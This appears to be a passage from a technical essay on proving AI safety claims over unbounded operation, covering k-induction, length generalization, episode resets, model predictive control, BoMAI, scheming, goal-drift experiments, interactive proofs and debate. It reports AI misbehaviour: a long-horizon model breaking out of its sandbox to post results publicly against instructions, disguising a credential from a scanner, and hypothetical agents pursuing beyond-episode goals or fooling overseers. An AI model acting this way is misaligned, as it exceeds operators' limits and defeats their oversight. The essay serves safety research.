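Amir and colleagues applied these methods to three neural networks that control computer systems. Their earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking. It could find violations but could prove a claim only under strong assumptions, such as that runs end after very few steps. Its successor, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until one of them succeeds or time runs out.

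| System | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which sets the speed of internet traffic | Eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent | Proved, k = 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually slows down if conditions stay poor | Proved, k = 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, which chooses video resolution | Stops favouring the highest resolution when downloads are slow | Proved, k = 1 | About 20 minutes |
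| DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs | Prefers to wait when no resources are free and the queue is full of identical jobs | Proved false in every such case | Seconds |

The Aurora results are stronger than a claim that something eventually happens. To prove the first one, Amir and colleagues showed that there are no two consecutive states in which conditions are excellent and Aurora doesn't speed up. So from any starting point, Aurora speeds up within two steps if conditions stay excellent.

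A proof can also reveal a general fault, as it did for DeepRM. Earlier work had found individual cases in which DeepRM failed to wait. The new proof showed that whenever all five jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM gives a higher probability to scheduling the second job than to waiting, however busy the machines are.

These networks are very small. Aurora's has 30 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output, or about 1,500 parameters. Each extra step in k-induction adds another copy of the network to the formula, which can increase the running time exponentially. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes an alternative, reachability analysis, which calculates the set of states a controller can reach and checks that none of them are bad.

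The Aurora proofs also assume very little about the internet. Aurora's input is a set of statistics from each of the last ten steps. At each step the oldest set drops out, and the proofs allow the new one to take any values that count as excellent or poor conditions. Proving most claims about how an AI system affects the world requires a much more detailed description of that world.

### Does behaviour on short inputs determine behaviour on long ones?

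Chen and colleagues ask a related question about learning. If we know how a system behaves on all inputs up to some length, and that its complexity is at most c, when is that enough to determine its behaviour on every input?

For each c there are finitely many descriptions of systems, so some sufficient length always exists. Chen and colleagues prove that a computer can find one exactly when a procedure can decide whether two given descriptions define the same behaviour. If we can compute a sufficient length, we can decide sameness by comparing the two systems on all inputs up to that length. Conversely, if we can decide sameness, we can list all the pairs of systems that differ, find the shortest input that separates each pair, and take the length of the longest of these inputs.

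Some of their results concern C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the totals. It corresponds closely to certain transformers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues settled the question for C-RASP in general in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026).

| Class of systems | Measure of complexity | Sufficient input length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
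| Context-free grammars | Length of description | No computable limit |
| C-RASP, simple one-layer programs | Largest constant T | Proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, restricted two-layer programs | T and number of heads K | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, all two-layer programs | Length of program | No computable limit |
| Transformers that round every number to p bits | p, vector dimension d and layers L | Exponential in a polynomial of p, d and L |

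Yang and colleagues show that general C-RASP has no computable limit by turning polynomial equations into programs. No procedure can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They break each equation into simple parts, the hardest of which is multiplication. To express x · y = z, they use inputs with n copies of the token x, followed by m blocks, each with n copies of z and one y. The input therefore contains n × m copies of z. C-RASP can compare only running totals, so each block also contains n copies of a second token that cancels the z's. The difference between the two totals gives the size of the current block. The finished program accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution.

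This result covers transformers that round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. If attention rounds too, a computable limit still exists, but it is exponential. Yang and colleagues show that this is unavoidable by giving an example of a transformer that accepts an input only if it contains at least 2ᵖ copies of one token. As with the toy agent, checking shorter inputs tells us nothing about what it does on longer ones.

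Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit limits for transformers with rounding throughout and no positional encoding. Two such transformers of the same shape that agree on all inputs up to the smaller of C₀ and C₁ agree on every input, where

C₀ = 2rLD|F|^(h+1) + 1

C₁ = (rL + |Σ|)! / ((rL)! |Σ|!)

Here L is the number of layers, D the dimension of the vectors, h the dimension of each attention head, |F| the number of values a number can take, |Σ| the size of the vocabulary, and r a constant.

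The proof relies on these transformers never returning to a state they have left. They therefore can't implement the toy agent, whose counter goes back to zero on "close". Never returning also keeps the longest path through the states short when the vocabulary is small. With two tokens and rL = 100, C₁ is 5,151. With 200,000 tokens, it is about 10³⁷². With 16-bit numbers and heads of dimension 64, C₀ is above 10³¹³ if r is at least 1. Even for this restricted kind of transformer, a realistic vocabulary makes the limit far too large to check in practice.

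Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random tests. If two models disagree on at most a fraction ε of random inputs of up to K tokens, and K is far enough above the limit, they disagree on less than 3ε of random inputs up to any greater length. Long tests can therefore be much more informative than many short ones. But the theorem assumes that every sequence of tokens of a given length is equally likely, so we can infer little from it about an attacker looking for one unusual prompt.

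A revealing input may also be simpler than its token count suggests. A thousand "open" tokens can be described in a few words. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that if repetition in inputs can be abbreviated this way, the sufficient length becomes polynomial for some of these classes, though the number of examples needed is still exponential.

All these results require a known limit on the system's complexity, and for a trained model the only known limit is usually the size of the network. Good behaviour on short inputs doesn't establish that training found a much simpler rule than that limit allows.

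### What is missing for large models

A language model's state consists of its weights, its context window and whatever it has stored elsewhere. We don't have a condition on that state that means "not seeking power" and that a machine can check.

We might train a classifier to recognise power-seeking from the model's internal activity, and use "the classifier detects nothing" as an invariant. We would then have to prove that no input can take the model from a state that passes to one that fails. Even if that were possible, we would still have to prove the third requirement, that a system in a passing state doesn't seek power. To do that, we would need to define power-seeking in terms of what the system does.

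Although the definition for a credential can refer to the system's own interface, the definition for flattering an administrator has to refer to the administrator. A proof about flattery therefore needs a description of how people respond to what the system writes.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

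Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. A car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. The paper's authors expect conditions to change over long periods, partly because powerful AI systems will change them. They also compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and a better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

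The proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε in every world the model allows, and there is a probability δ that the real world isn't one of them. The overall probability of harm is then only guaranteed to be at most ε + δ. Reducing ε to one in a billion achieves little if δ is one in a hundred, and the proof doesn't provide an estimate of δ. Bridge engineers have the same problem, but they can measure the strength of steel, whereas a world model for an AI may also have to predict how people respond to persuasion.

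Skalse and colleagues want world models to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. A model can allow for everything that might happen instead of predicting what will, as the Aurora proofs did with network statistics. This reduces δ but makes the proof harder. For example, a world model that allows for every way an administrator might react will include administrators who give their passwords to anyone who asks. Under that model, the only provably safe systems may be those that can't send messages to administrators.

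## Does dividing a system's operation into episodes make the claim finite?

A developer who can't prove anything about unlimited operation might restart the system regularly and prove something about each episode, the stretch between one restart and the next. At each restart, the operator resets some or all of the system's state. The never-claim then becomes "for every episode e, nothing bad happens in e". This still covers infinitely many episodes, but they may all be alike.

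Suppose that every episode lasts at most T steps, starts from the same state s₀ and accepts the same inputs, those of at most n tokens. Write Bad(s, x, t) for "started in state s on input x, the system issues itself a credential within t steps". The claim about all episodes is then

∀e ∀x ∀t ≤ T ¬Bad(s₀, x, t)

with x limited to n tokens. The number e doesn't appear in the condition, so we can drop "for every episode". Only bounded quantifiers remain, and one finite check covers every episode there will ever be.

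If the operator restarts the original toy agent after every 500 tokens and resets its counter to zero, the counter can't go above 500. The agent therefore never issues itself a credential, no matter how many episodes it runs. Without the restarts, it would issue one after 1,000 "open" tokens in a row.

### When something survives the restart

Now suppose the agent keeps its counter in a file that the restart doesn't change. Two episodes with 500 "open" tokens each then lead to a credential at the end of the second, although neither episode would if the counter started from zero.

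In general, let sₑ be the state in which episode e starts. The next starting state depends on this one and on the input xₑ:

sₑ₊₁ = F(sₑ, xₑ)

The claim is now that for every e and every sequence of inputs x₀, ..., xₑ, nothing bad happens in episode e when it starts from sₑ. Since sₑ depends on all the earlier inputs, we can no longer drop e, so the claim again has an unbounded quantifier.

Keeping the episodes short doesn't make the claim finite. An agent could simulate a program p, one step per episode, save its progress in a file that can grow, and issue itself a credential once p halts. Each episode is short, but the agent misbehaves if and only if p halts, so no procedure can decide for every such agent whether it will ever misbehave.

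If the file has a fixed size, we can treat its contents as part of the input and check every combination of file and input. This check is finite, but it may be stricter than necessary. The toy agent fails if its file starts at 999, whether or not the file could ever contain that number.

### Ending in a state from which the next episode is safe

A less wasteful solution is to find a set S of starting states that meets three conditions:

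1. The first episode starts in S.
2. If an episode starts in S, nothing bad happens in it, whatever the input.
3. If an episode starts in S, it also ends in S.

This is an inductive invariant in which each "step" is a whole episode.

The third condition is easy to overlook. With episodes of 500 tokens, let S be "the counter is at most 499". An episode that starts in S can't take the counter past 999, so nothing bad happens in it. But it may leave the counter at 999, and the first "open" of the next episode then leads to a credential. If the interface supplies "close" as the last token of every episode, the counter always ends at zero and the file does no harm.

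### A cart on a short track

Engineers meet the same problem in model predictive control, a method for steering vehicles and machines. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then makes a new plan from the resulting state. Each plan can satisfy all the limits and still lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. *Recursive feasibility* shows a run in which this happens and gives a car's anti-lock brakes as a hypothetical example.

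Suppose a cart is on a track 20 metres long. At each step the controller can change the cart's speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves a number of metres equal to its new speed. The controller looks two steps ahead and picks the plan that takes the cart furthest without leaving the track.

After four steps the cart is at 10 metres with speed 4. The best plan is to move at speed 5 twice, which would take the cart to exactly 20 metres. The controller carries out the first move and the cart reaches 15 metres. Even the hardest braking now takes it to 19 metres and then to 22, so no acceptable plan is left.

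The solution is to require every plan to end with the cart at rest on the track. A cart at rest can stay at rest, so these states form a control invariant set, meaning that from each state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. Engineers call the set in which every plan must end the terminal set.

With this requirement, a controller that starts with an acceptable plan will have one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual proof, which constructs a new plan from the current one by removing the step the controller has just carried out and adding a step at the end that stays in the terminal set. For the cart, the added step is to stand still. The new plan is acceptable from the new state, although the controller may find a better one.

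If the controller plans five steps ahead and every plan ends at rest, the cart passes through 1, 3, 6, 10, 14, 17 and 19 metres and stops at 20. If it plans two steps ahead, the cart can't exceed one metre per step and takes 20 steps to cover the same distance. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes the general trade-off, in which a small terminal set rules out more starting states and a longer plan can make some of them usable again. A larger terminal set would also help, but *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) warns that control invariant sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems.

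The proof assumes that the model of the cart is exact and that the limits never change. If the brakes sometimes fail, or somebody shortens the track, the old plan may no longer work.

The same idea can protect a system whose controller nobody understands. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), a learned controller may propose any action. A filter lets the action through if it can find a plan from the resulting state into the terminal set, and otherwise follows the last plan it found. Suppose the learned controller proposes speed 5 when the cart is at 10 metres with speed 4. The cart would move to 15 metres and need another 10 to stop, ending at 25, so the filter rejects the proposal. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the method from linear to nonlinear systems. It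 leaves a margin around the planned path to allow for errors in the model, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability.

For a software agent, the terminal set might be "switched off, with no scheduled jobs and no copies running". A filter could then block any action that would leave the operator unable to bring the agent into that state. The hard part is listing everything that would have to stop.

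### What a reset leaves behind

A restart normally clears a model's context window, but much else can carry state into the next episode.

| What carries state | Example | What a full reset would take |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Notes or code that the agent saved | Restoring a clean copy |
| Memory features | Summaries of earlier conversations | Erasing them |
| Weight updates | Further training on last week's runs | Restoring the old weights |
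| Other copies | An instance that is still running and sends messages | Resetting all copies together |
| People | An administrator whom the agent has persuaded | Usually impossible |
| The rest of the world | Published code, or money the agent has spent | Often impossible |

*Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes long-horizon agents, which may work for days on one task and then end, from persistent agents, whose state carries over after a task and influences later activity. A long-horizon agent can still have true episodes, but a persistent agent's "episodes" may only be the units by which the developer bills for its work.

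State that survives a reset can cause trouble in two ways. The first is by changing how the system behaves next, as the counter file did. A check that covers every possible input already accounts for some of these changes. For example, if the agent has persuaded an administrator to send it unusual instructions, the check has already covered those instructions.

The other problem is that effects can add up across episodes, and checking every input doesn't prevent this. If an agent rents at most one server per episode and never returns any, it may control 1,000 servers after 1,000 episodes. A claim about the total has to include the number of servers in the state, and the operator has to limit that number or return the servers at the end of each episode.

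### The agent in the sealed room

An AI system might also have no interest in what happens after its episode ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

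BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over and BoMAI has received all of the episode's rewards. Any power it gained outside would therefore come too late to increase its reward. AIXI, by contrast, would eventually seek power to control its own rewards, according to Cohen and colleagues.

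The episodes don't all start from the same state, because BoMAI remembers everything it has seen and keeps improving its model of the world. The argument depends on which rewards BoMAI counts, not on a reset between episodes.

But BoMAI might learn the wrong model, in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds instead of what the operator typed. This model and the correct one fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the wrong model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

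To prevent this, BoMAI gives a lower initial probability to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies that probability by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts out 10²⁰ times less likely, other things being equal. The hope is that a model in which the outside world affects rewards during the episode has to keep track of that world, and so needs more cells.

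Cohen and colleagues call a model of the world benign, roughly, if the rewards of an episode don't depend on what the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. Their theorem states that the probability of

∃i₀ ∀i > i₀ (the model BoMAI uses in episode i is benign)

approaches 1 as β approaches 0. In words, with a strong enough penalty, it is very likely that BoMAI will be unambitious from some episode on.

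The event inside the probability has the same form as "eventually stops acquiring resources for good", so watching episodes can neither confirm nor refute it. The theorem also gives no estimate of i₀, so an operator would never know whether the dangerous period was over. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer only informal arguments about that period. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same gap.

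The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers. This requires such a large collection of models that nobody could run the agent in practice.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this with data from a public leaderboard, where the better-performing agents used more memory in larger environments. This is weak evidence about an agent that models the whole world.
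- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The physical argument also needs a room that lets no information out while the door is closed.

Even if all of this holds, the operator eventually leaves the room and acts on what the agent said. BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, so its advice can be bad even if it is unambitious. Cohen and colleagues also consider that it might threaten the operator with harm outside the room, but they think the operator could defeat such a threat by leaving and doing nothing.

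### Goals that reach past the episode

BoMAI is explicitly programmed to maximise the current episode's reward. Training a neural network on short episodes, however, only selects networks that behave well during those episodes, and a network might do that for many reasons.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines one such reason, which is that a system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. This requires a beyond-episode goal, which concerns what happens after the episode ends. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a unit that seems natural to people, such as one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pushes the model to get good results. If what a model does in one conversation affects its reward in the next, the incentivised episode is longer than a conversation, even if the developers call each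 conversation an episode.

Short episodes don't rule out goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose one model's goal is to get a high reward in this episode. Another's is to control a lot of money next year, and it expects its developers to retrain it if it performs badly now. Both do their best in every training episode and earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the first. Their behavior would differ only when the second detected a real opportunity to pursue its goal.

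Carlsmith considers two ways a beyond-episode goal could arise. A model might acquire one for reasons unrelated to its reward, just as people who learn to value something rarely stop caring about it at the end of the day. Or training might produce such a goal because it motivates good performance. He also discusses adversarial training, in which developers look for cases where a model gives up reward now for an advantage later and train against this behaviour. A model that recognises these tests could pass them without changing its goal.

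None of this shows that such goals are likely. Training rewards short-term results directly, so a desire for them may be the easiest for a model to learn. But that is a prediction about training, which the length of the episodes doesn't prove.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to shorten the incentivised episode to a single step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Suppose an agent first writes a test for its code and then writes code to pass the test. It can learn to write an easy test, because this leads to a reward at the next step. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximise only

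immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this step

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later on. The easy test then earns nothing extra from the code that passes it. The agent can still learn far-sighted behaviour, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

This removes the reward for multi-step strategies that the overseer wouldn't approve of. An agent can still learn to fool the overseer within one step, which *MONA* describes as an easier problem. As with any training method, removing the reward for a long-term goal doesn't prove that the model has no such goal.

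### How agents behave in long runs

Experiments with language models suggest that what an agent carries forward matters more than how long it has been running. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio, with 20 random seeds for each experiment. In one version, the agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then returned to buying low-emission shares in all 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all of its earlier holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its main goal after only 16 rounds.

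To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

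*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a similar simulation. Under pressure to abandon their goal, they showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The models were then given the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for 10 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered. Each experiment had only five or ten runs, but the results illustrate the problem with carried state well, because a model that passed from a clean start could fail when it inherited a drifted run.

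Early good behaviour can be misleading even within one run. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order. In one experiment, the instructions told the agent to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first, but by the ninth task it was violating them every time. This drift was towards caution, and the agents rarely drifted the other way, but a tester who looked only at the first task would still have been wrong about the ninth.

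Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as it would if each step had a fixed chance of going wrong. It concludes that passing a test of typical length gives almost no information about what happens 20 steps later. That conclusion seems too strong, because under a geometric law an accurate success rate at one length predicts the rate at every other. But short tests rarely give an accurate rate. An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten 50-step runs could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 74% at that length, and would then complete only 5% of 500-step runs.

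The geometric law also has exceptions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs could exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the context window filling up. The survey also warns that an agent that compresses its history to save space may drop safety instructions that haven't been relevant recently.

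OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that occurred outside a simulation. They appeared during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed them. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to a public code repository, as the benchmark's instructions said to do. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so tests on those models couldn't have revealed the problem.

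OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other participants had already copied the method. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. Restarting OpenAI's model would not have undone any of this.

In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the failures they missed were minor. OpenAI gives no numbers for this improvement, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

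### One certificate or many

If a developer can find a suitable set S, one proof covers all episodes. For a system that learns, uses tools and deals with people, it may be impossible to describe such a set. The alternative is to certify the system for one period at a time. Before each period, an evaluator examines the system's current state, including its weights, files and permissions, and decides whether to renew the certificate.

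This is easier because the evaluator needs to consider only one starting state and can take recent changes into account. But a certificate for this month doesn't guarantee one for next month. The cart that looked only two steps ahead had an acceptable plan at every step until it reached a step where it had none. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that safety filters avoid this as long as the terminal set is invariant, because each short plan then ends where the system can remain safe indefinitely. Similarly, the operator of an AI system must be able to shut it down safely whenever the evaluator refuses a renewal, and each certificate should cover that shutdown as well as normal operation.

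Certificates can also be wrong, and small risks add up over many episodes. Suppose that each episode has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in a million episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 100 million. If the episodes never end, no fixed risk is small enough, because the probability of at least one failure approaches 100%. The total stays limited only if the risk keeps shrinking. For example, risks that start at 0.5% and halve each period never add up to more than 1%. An evaluator would therefore have to become steadily more reliable for as long as the system runs.

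Failures may not be independent, since every episode may use the same weights. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the weights contain a flaw that makes every episode fail, and without that flaw no episode fails. The probability of at least one failure in a million episodes is then only one in a million, but if one episode fails, they all do.

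## What can an interactive proof establish about an unbounded claim?

An evaluator who has to renew a certificate every month could ask an AI system for help, perhaps even the one under review. The system may be far more capable than the evaluator, who has no particular reason to trust it. Interactive proofs suit this situation. In an interactive proof, a strong prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, who should end up convinced of true claims but not false ones.

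Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, borrows an example from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. The prover claims that two wallets have different colours, but the verifier can't tell red from green, and the wallets look the same to her. She holds them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

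The example has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover who follows the protocol will very probably convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, even the most powerful prover has only a small probability of convincing her. A common choice is to require that the verifier accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3 (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020, *MIP\*=RE*). Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error as rare as we like.

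### Checking more inputs than anyone could run

The standard verifier runs in time polynomial in the length of the claim, so it can read only short messages. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that such verifiers can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. They can't check problems outside PSPACE because a computer with polynomial memory could explore every possible conversation, one branch at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier.

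PSPACE includes many bounded never-claims. Suppose an agent always finishes quickly and a prover claims that no input of n bits leads to a credential. Trying the inputs one by one would take 2ⁿ runs. *An Application of Quantum Finite Automata to Interactive Proof Systems* notes that Shamir's proof builds on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, whose method lets the verifier avoid nearly all of this work:

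1. Write a polynomial f whose m variables are the bits of an input and of a complete record of a run on it. Choose f so that it equals 1 if the record is correct and contains a credential, and 0 for every other combination of bits. The claim is then that f adds up to 0 over all 2ᵐ combinations.
2. The prover adds up f over every bit except the first, leaves the first as a variable z, and sends the resulting polynomial g(z). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
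3. She picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g(r), treating the second bit in the same way.
4. After m rounds, random numbers have replaced all the bits, and the verifier calculates f at those numbers herself.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than 2ᵐ. If the claim is false, the prover can pass the first check only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few values, so the random r almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The verifier then detects the false claim through its own calculation at the end.

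The verifier's work grows polynomially in m, but the prover must still add up 2ᵐ terms unless there is a shortcut. Without one, no machine could do this for prompts of a million tokens. The method also needs a formula for the forbidden event, and nobody has one for an event such as flattering an administrator.

### Unlimited messages, one prover

If messages can have any finite length and the verifier can take as long as she needs, provided she always stops, a single prover with unlimited power can establish exactly the Σ₁ claims, which are the confirmable ones.

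A prover can establish every true Σ₁ claim. For example, to show that the toy agent can misbehave, the prover sends the input "1,000 'open' tokens" and the number 1,000, and the verifier runs the agent on that input for 1,000 steps.

To see that a prover can't establish more, we fix a strategy for the prover, meaning a rule that gives a reply to every possible series of questions. Only the verifier's coin flips can now change the conversation, and they form a tree with two branches at each flip. Every branch ends, because the verifier always stops, so by König's lemma the tree is finite. The strategy therefore has to answer only finitely many questions, and we can write it as a finite table.

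A computer can go through all such tables and calculate exactly how often each would convince the verifier. If the claim is true, the computer will eventually find a table that succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. If it is false, no table succeeds more than a third of the time. The search therefore confirms every true claim and no false ones, so the claims are confirmable.

Conversation and randomness are useful because they save the verifier time. If she is limited to polynomial time, they expand the class of claims she can check from NP to PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. She can check no more with them than with a single message containing a certificate if her time is unlimited.

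No protocol of this kind works for every system that never issues itself a credential, because that property isn't confirmable. A prover with a halting oracle could determine which programs run forever, but it couldn't convince the verifier about some of them. Stanford's lecture slides *Unsolvable Problems Part Two* make this point about every question that isn't confirmable. The prover couldn't even show that it had an oracle, because an ordinary computer with the right finite table would give the same answers.

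A prover can still establish individual never-claims by sending a proof or an inductive invariant, such as "the counter is at most 999" for the repaired toy agent. But there is no ZFC proof to send for the program q, which searches for a ZFC proof of its own safety.

Interaction is more useful when a proof exists but is too long to read. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a line of work, beginning with Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, on protocols that let a very fast verifier check any NP statement. "This system has a safety proof of at most a billion symbols" is such a statement if we write the billion in unary, so an AI system could convince a person that a proof exists without anyone reading it. These protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power, but engineers already use them widely.

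### Each quantifier as a move

Two provers can debate claims at higher levels, with a defender arguing that the claim is true and a challenger arguing that it is false. The defender names an object for each "there exists", and the challenger names one for each "for all". The verifier then checks whether the condition R holds for those objects.

For example, the claim that a system always eventually complies with a shutdown request is Π₂. The challenger names an input and a shutdown request in it, and the defender answers with a step number. The verifier runs the system up to that step and checks whether it has shut down. If the claim is true, the defender has a winning answer to every challenge. If it is false, the challenger can name a request that the system never obeys, and the defender has no winning answer.

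*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Its analysis replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. A debate in which Alice chooses x and Bob then chooses y settles claims of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. With n moves, debate reaches level n of the polynomial hierarchy, a scaled-down version of the arithmetical hierarchy in which every quantifier ranges over short strings. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

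Complexity theorists had studied similar games long before. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Chandra and co-authors in 1981 and Feige and Kilian in 1997. Competition between provers can make up for a very weak verifier. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) shows that a randomised verifier with a fixed, finite memory can check every decidable question if one prover sees everything the other sends and reveals nothing in return.

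Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a question about a very long run. Alice states what the system's state will be after T steps and after T/2 steps. If her final state is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. She then states the system's state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. For a run of 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸, 60 halvings leave a single step, which the judge can check. This works only for deterministic systems, and the debaters have to know what happens in the run.

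Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The analogy weakens further when the quantifiers are unbounded. In the polynomial hierarchy, each move is a string of bounded length, so a debater with enough time can find the best move by trying them all. In the arithmetical hierarchy, moves can be arbitrarily long, and there may be no algorithm that finds the best one.

### When the challenger finds nothing

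Suppose the claim that the toy agent never issues itself a credential is false, but the challenger has tried only inputs of up to 20 tokens and has no counterexample to name. The defender wins, and the verifier accepts the false claim. She has learned only that this challenger didn't find a counterexample.

Giving the challenger more time doesn't fully solve the problem. Because the never-claim is undecidable, any time limit that a computer can calculate from a system's code will be too short to refute some false never-claims.

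An honest defender of a Σ₂ claim has a similar problem. Suppose the claim is that, on a given input, a system eventually stops acquiring resources for good. The defender must name a step t after which the system acquires nothing more, and the challenger wins by naming a later acquisition. The claim may be true even if the defender doesn't know such a t.

No computer program can supply a suitable t for every system of which the claim is true, however large the numbers it outputs. If one could, we could settle the claim for any system by using a halting oracle to check whether the program ever outputs a step and, if it does, whether the system ever acquires anything after that step. But a halting oracle can't settle Σ₂-complete questions.

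The table shows which honest moves a debater can find by searching and which results settle the claim.

| Level | Moves | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Conclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | Defender names a | A search finds a | Defender has no winning move | Defender wins |
| Π₁ | Challenger names a | Challenger has no winning move | A search finds a | Challenger wins |
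| Π₂ | Challenger names a, defender answers b | A search finds b | The right a may be uncomputable | None |
| Σ₂ | Defender names a, challenger answers b | The right a may be uncomputable | A search finds b | None |

At the second level, a debater may lose only because they chose the wrong move. A single debate about the claim that a system "always eventually complies" shows at most that the system complied with one request.

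Soundness is also a weaker guarantee in debate than it is with one prover. The colour-blind verifier can catch a liar without help, but the judge of a debate relies on the other debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, with proper incentives to debate, one of which tells the truth. Irving and colleagues' central assumption was that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

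### Debaters with limited computing power

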